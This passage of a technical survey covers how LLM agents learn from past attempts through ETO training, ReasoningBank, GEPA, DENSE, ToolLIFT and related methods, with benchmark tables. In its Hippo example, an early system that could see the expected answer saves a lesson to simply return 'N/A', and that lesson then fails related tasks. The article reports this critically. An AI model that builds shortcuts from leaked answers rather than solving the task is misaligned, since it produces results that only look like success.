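Here π_ref is the agent before this stage, β controls how far training may move the agent away from π_ref, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each logarithm is a sum with one term per action, so training pushes up the probability of every action in the winner and pushes down the probability of every action in the loser.

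If both trajectories start with identical text, the terms for that text cancel. Suppose the winner opens both records, while the loser opens the first and then guesses. Training then neither encourages nor discourages the shared first call, and instead teaches the agent to open the second record rather than guess. But if the agent explained its first call in different words in the two attempts, training would favour one wording and discourage the other. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a failed attempt as wrong from its first action, although the mistake may come much later.

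They tested it with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The average rewards, out of 100, were:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
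| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

The agent evidently learned something from failures that it did not learn from additional successes. Song and colleagues also tried training on pairs of single steps. They replayed the expert's trajectory up to some point, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. This scored 62.8 on WebShop at best, slightly below imitation alone. They blame inaccurate estimates of each action's quality, which is consistent with the trouble other methods have had with noisy step scores.

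ETO depended heavily on the demonstrations. Without them, it lowered the untrained model's WebShop reward from 17.9 to 12.5, whereas training the model to imitate its own successes raised it to 48.4. Repeating the cycle stopped helping after two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld, and after one on ALFWorld.

### Writing the lesson down

A trajectory is text, so a language model can read it and say what went wrong. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent that fails a task writes a reflection on the failure and reads it in later attempts. ExpeL, also from 2023, extracts general insights from successful and failed trajectories and carries them over to other tasks. According to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a model can add, edit, upvote or downvote an insight, and the program deletes it when its count reaches zero. Agent Workflow Memory stores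 procedures instead of advice. It turns successful trajectories into reusable templates of actions, as *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) explains.

| Method | What it reads | What it writes | When the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | A failed attempt and its feedback | A reflection | On later attempts |
| ExpeL | Successes and failures on training tasks | General insights | On every new task, along with similar past trajectories |
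| Agent Workflow Memory | Successes | Templates of actions | On new tasks they seem relevant to |
| ReasoningBank | Successes and failures, as a judge model labels them | Short strategies and warnings | On new tasks similar to the old one |
| GEPA | Attempts, scores and written feedback | A revised prompt | On every task |

A stored procedure can supply a step that a score for immediate gain would miss. In an example from *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), a small agent has to make payments to people named in a note about a trip. Without memory, it reads the note, calls a function that doesn't exist, and then rereads the same documentation until it runs out of steps. When given a stronger agent's workflow, which includes an instruction to look up each name's contact identity first, it completes the payments, which depend on that lookup even though the lookup itself pays nobody.

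Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, developed a memory that needs no verified answers. After each task, a judge model decides whether the attempt succeeded. The program then extracts several items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a fuller explanation, and adds them to the store. When a new task arrives, it finds the most similar past tasks and puts their items into the agent's instructions. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the success rates were:

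| Agent's model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank also solved 3.4 to 4.6 percentage points more software issues than an agent without memory. On WebArena's shopping tasks, it solved 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures added. The difference is about six tasks, but *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) likewise found that failed runs provide guidance that successful ones don't.

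The evidence is weakest for tasks that involve several websites, where combining results should matter most. Only 29 of the WebArena tasks are of this kind, and ReasoningBank solved one or two more of them than the agent without memory did, depending on the model.

### GEPA: testing each lesson before keeping it

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, rewrite the agent's prompt instead of adding to a store. Their method improves systems made of several prompted steps, or modules, and repeats a short cycle:

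1. Run the system on a few training tasks and collect the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
2. Show these to a language model, along with one module's current prompt, and ask it to work out what caused the successes and failures and to revise the prompt.
3. Run the revised system on the same few tasks and keep it only if the score improves.

GEPA keeps developing any version of the prompt that has the best score on at least one task, so a version that handles an unusual case stays in use even if its average score is low. Agrawal and colleagues describe the second step as implicit credit assignment.

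One result was a prompt for the second search in a system that answers HotpotQA questions. The original prompt was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first results. The new one explains that the first results usually cover only one part of the question, and that the second query should look for the missing part. For example, if the first results describe a song and the question asks about its album, the query should be about the album. This is a rule for combining two results, and it is hard to see how a score for either search could express it.

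With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were:

| Test | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Average of six tests | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per test, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GEPA's two largest leads over GRPO were on the tests that require several documents, but it scored lower than GRPO on competition mathematics. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's HotpotQA score from 38.0 to 65.7.

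GEPA's lead in this experiment is hard to generalise for two reasons. GRPO may have been a weak baseline, because it gained only 1 point on HotpotQA, far less than reinforcement learning gained on multi-hop questions in Search-R1's experiments. The system also always makes its second search, which corresponds to p = 1 in the two-record problem. GEPA therefore had to learn how to use the first result, but not whether the first call was worth making.

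The two-record problem shows why a written lesson can be efficient. If p and q are both 0.1, the agent succeeds 50.5% of the time. An agent that follows the lesson "open both records" always succeeds, and about four attempts with each prompt would reveal the difference. The lesson "open the first record" raises success only to 55%, which would take almost 1,000 attempts with each prompt to detect. A lesson that names the whole combination changes both calls at once, so its benefit is easy to detect, but the model has to think of the combination first.

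### DENSE: five kinds of feedback on one attempt

If the lesson depends on what the reader notices, how the trajectory is presented matters. *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a protocol called REFIT. An agent attempts a task once, and several methods each write feedback on that attempt. For each method, the agent then retries the task in a fresh copy of the environment, with only that method's feedback carried over. Methods without special access never see the hidden tests or their results.

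The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 jobs to do at a command line. Four models attempted each task three times, except that DeepSeek skipped eight tasks that require looking at images or video. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the feedback wherever a separate model was needed:

- **Advice only.** The feedback model sees the task description but not the attempt.
- **Self-reflection.** The agent gets the raw transcript and draws its own conclusions.
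- **All at once.** The feedback model reads the complete attempt and labels every action from 0 (effective) to −2 (fatal), with reasons. It may mark an action down because of what happened later.
- **Step by step.** The feedback model labels each action from the transcript up to that point, without its result or anything later. It judges whether the decision was sensible at the time.
- **DENSE.** The feedback is a tree of evidence.

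To build the tree, the model groups consecutive actions into subtasks, then groups those into larger ones. It condenses repeated attempts into a "shortcut" that lists the dead ends, the approach that worked and the observations that support it. It passes unsolved problems up the tree and marks one as solved only if a later observation shows that the agent fixed it. The final report covers finished subtasks briefly and unfinished ones in detail.

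The percentages of tasks that passed every test were:

| Feedback | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 44.6 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 |
| Advice only | 41.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 43.8 |
| Self-reflection | 38.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 46.1 |
| All at once | 44.6 | 62.1 | 73.0 | 47.9 |
| Step by step | 42.7 | 65.4 | 73.0 | 46.8 |
| DENSE | 52.4 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 50.9 |
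| Transcript plus hidden test results | 44.9 | 66.7 | 83.9 | 53.9 |

Labeling all the steps at once, with later events in view, did not consistently help more than labeling them one by one, even though Fan and colleagues found that judges struggle most with steps whose usefulness becomes clear only later. Averaged over the four models, the success rate was 56.9% with all-at-once feedback and 57.0% with step-by-step feedback.

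This comparison only partly isolates the effect of hindsight. The step-by-step report still included the tool results, so the agent could see later events that the labeller hadn't seen. The labeller also made a separate call for every action, at almost nine times the cost in the GPT-5.5 runs, and this extra attention to each action may have made up for the missing hindsight. The best possible label was 0, so an enabling call looked the same as any other effective action unless the written reasons explained its purpose.

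DENSE used hindsight differently, to work out what the results established together and what the agent still had to do. It beat the better of the two labelling methods by 2.6 to 7.9 points. With GPT-5.5, replacing the tree with a single summary lowered success from 75.7% to 72.7%, and keeping the tree but removing the shortcuts and problem tracking lowered it to 72.3%. These drops are only eight and nine attempts out of 267.

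One task has almost the same form as the two records. The agent had to recover a 23-character password and write it to a file. On its first attempt, Kimi found one fragment of 11 characters and another of 12, but it kept searching and never wrote the file. DENSE's report contained the joined fragments and a note that the result still had to go into the file. On its next attempt, Kimi checked the fragments, wrote the password and passed after three tool calls. With the other four kinds of feedback, it made 25 to 47 calls and wrote no file. Over three repetitions, Kimi succeeded twice with DENSE and never with the other kinds of feedback.

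Most of the other methods also had the fragments. The step-by-step report included both, and the agent with all-at-once feedback printed the joined password before stopping. DENSE added the connection between the fragments and the unfinished requirement. It also gave the agent a candidate answer, which helps only because REFIT repeats the same task. Liu and colleagues leave transfer to other tasks as an open question.

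Some of DENSE's advantage has little to do with credit assignment. With self-reflection, MiniMax failed 36 retries of tasks it had solved on the first attempt. In 27 of those retries it made no tool calls, perhaps because the transcript made the work look finished. This never happened with DENSE's report. Retries with DENSE also used 19% to 44% fewer tokens than the first attempts.

### ToolLIFT: learning where each argument comes from

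A lesson about a particular tool is no use to an agent with different tools. You, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ToolLIFT*, therefore extract patterns that refer to what tools do. A language model separates each tool's function from its subject area, and a program sorts the functions into 30 groups. It then counts how often one group follows another in past trajectories:

w(c, c′) = times c′ came directly after c / times any group came directly after c

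These shares form a graph. A new tool joins the group with the most similar function and inherits that group's connections, so the graph can suggest what usually comes next even if no trajectory contains the new tool.

The agent uses the graph to plan a complete sequence of functions, then chooses a tool for each function and fills in the arguments. For every argument, it has to state whether the value comes directly from the request or from the output of a particular earlier call. In the *Love Bites* example, the second search would take the band's name from the output of the first.

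ToolLIFT changes the model's weights by training the planner and the tool-caller with GRPO, using rewards that compare a whole plan with a reference plan. An argument earns nothing if the agent gets the type of source wrong. A reference to an earlier call must name the right call, while a direct value can earn partial credit if its wording is similar to the reference plan's. This teaches the agent which results to use in which calls without estimating how useful any result was.

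You and colleagues tested it on tasks with tools that were absent from training. The table gives the percentage of fully correct plans for ToolLIFT and ToolRL, which rewards matching calls and was usually the strongest rival:

| Unfamiliar tools | Llama 8B: ToolRL | Llama 8B: ToolLIFT | Qwen 7B: ToolRL | Qwen 7B: ToolLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyLifeAPIs | 64.6 | 69.3 | 65.2 | 66.2 |
| Seal-Tools | 53.4 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 56.6 |
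| ToolAlpaca | 35.8 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 44.4 |

The gains on new tools range from 1.0 to 9.0 points, compared with 0.1 to 1.5 on familiar ones. On DailyLifeAPIs, removing the graph lowered the Llama model's accuracy to 60.9%. Scoring arguments only by exact match lowered it to 58.0% and raised the share of wrongly identified sources from 5.5% to 10.2%. Accuracy fell the most, to 53.6%, when deliberate mistakes were no longer added to the plans during training, so much of the benefit on new tools depends on teaching the tool-caller to cope with a faulty plan.

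The method assumes that each argument has a single source. This works for an identifier, but an argument that depends on comparing two records needs both, a case that You and colleagues leave for future work. The graph also counts only functions that directly follow each other. A reference can point to any earlier call, but the graph doesn't show that a result from the third call tends to matter at the tenth.

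### When the lesson credits the wrong cause

An agent's written explanation of a failure can be specific and plausible but wrong. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. The agent concludes that it did things in the wrong order and saves the advice to reorder the steps and try again, which would repeat the mistake. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a related failure in a board game, in which the agent lost because of much earlier decisions but its reflection focused on the final position.

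*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) found similar errors by tracing how agents turned failed attempts into lessons. Some credited steps that had contributed to the failure, and others blamed unrelated causes. In *Honest Lying*, a Reflexion agent wrote 121 reflections in 16 household environments, and none named the right object to look for. The paper classes these environments as frozen, so the figure isn't a general error rate, but the agent could solve some of them without memory.

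One bad lesson can make an agent fail several tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes a task that asked which of a user's software repositories had more than 100 stars, where the expected answer was "N/A". An early version of the system had access to that answer and saved the advice to return "N/A" if nothing exceeded the threshold. It retrieved this lesson on three related tasks and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version excluded lucky successes and hid the answer from the model that wrote the lessons. This version saved a procedure for sorting and checking the repositories, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Since both changes were made together, it isn't clear which one mattered.

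Lessons can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents whose earlier experience no longer matched how a tool worked succeeded 46% of the time. Success rose to 88% when the researchers replaced that experience with a hand-written history in which the agent checked its work, because the agents copied the checking. Tests that rely on tidy, hand-written histories may therefore make memory look safer than it is.

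An agent can track how well its lessons work and remove the bad ones. *APEx* (2026) stores each memory with a win rate, the share of the memory's uses that ended in success. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) describes MemRL as similarly updating its estimate of each memory's usefulness from the rewards that follow.

This recreates the original credit problem with lessons instead of calls. Suppose one lesson is to open the first record, another is to open the second, and a third is irrelevant. The agent sees each lesson half the time, independently of the others. It always succeeds when it has both useful lessons, and succeeds half the time otherwise. Each useful lesson then has a win rate of 75%, even though neither helps alone, and the irrelevant one has a win rate of 62.5%, even though it contributes nothing. The program would have to test the two useful lessons as a pair to discover that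 they help only in combination, and a store of 100 lessons contains 4,950 pairs.
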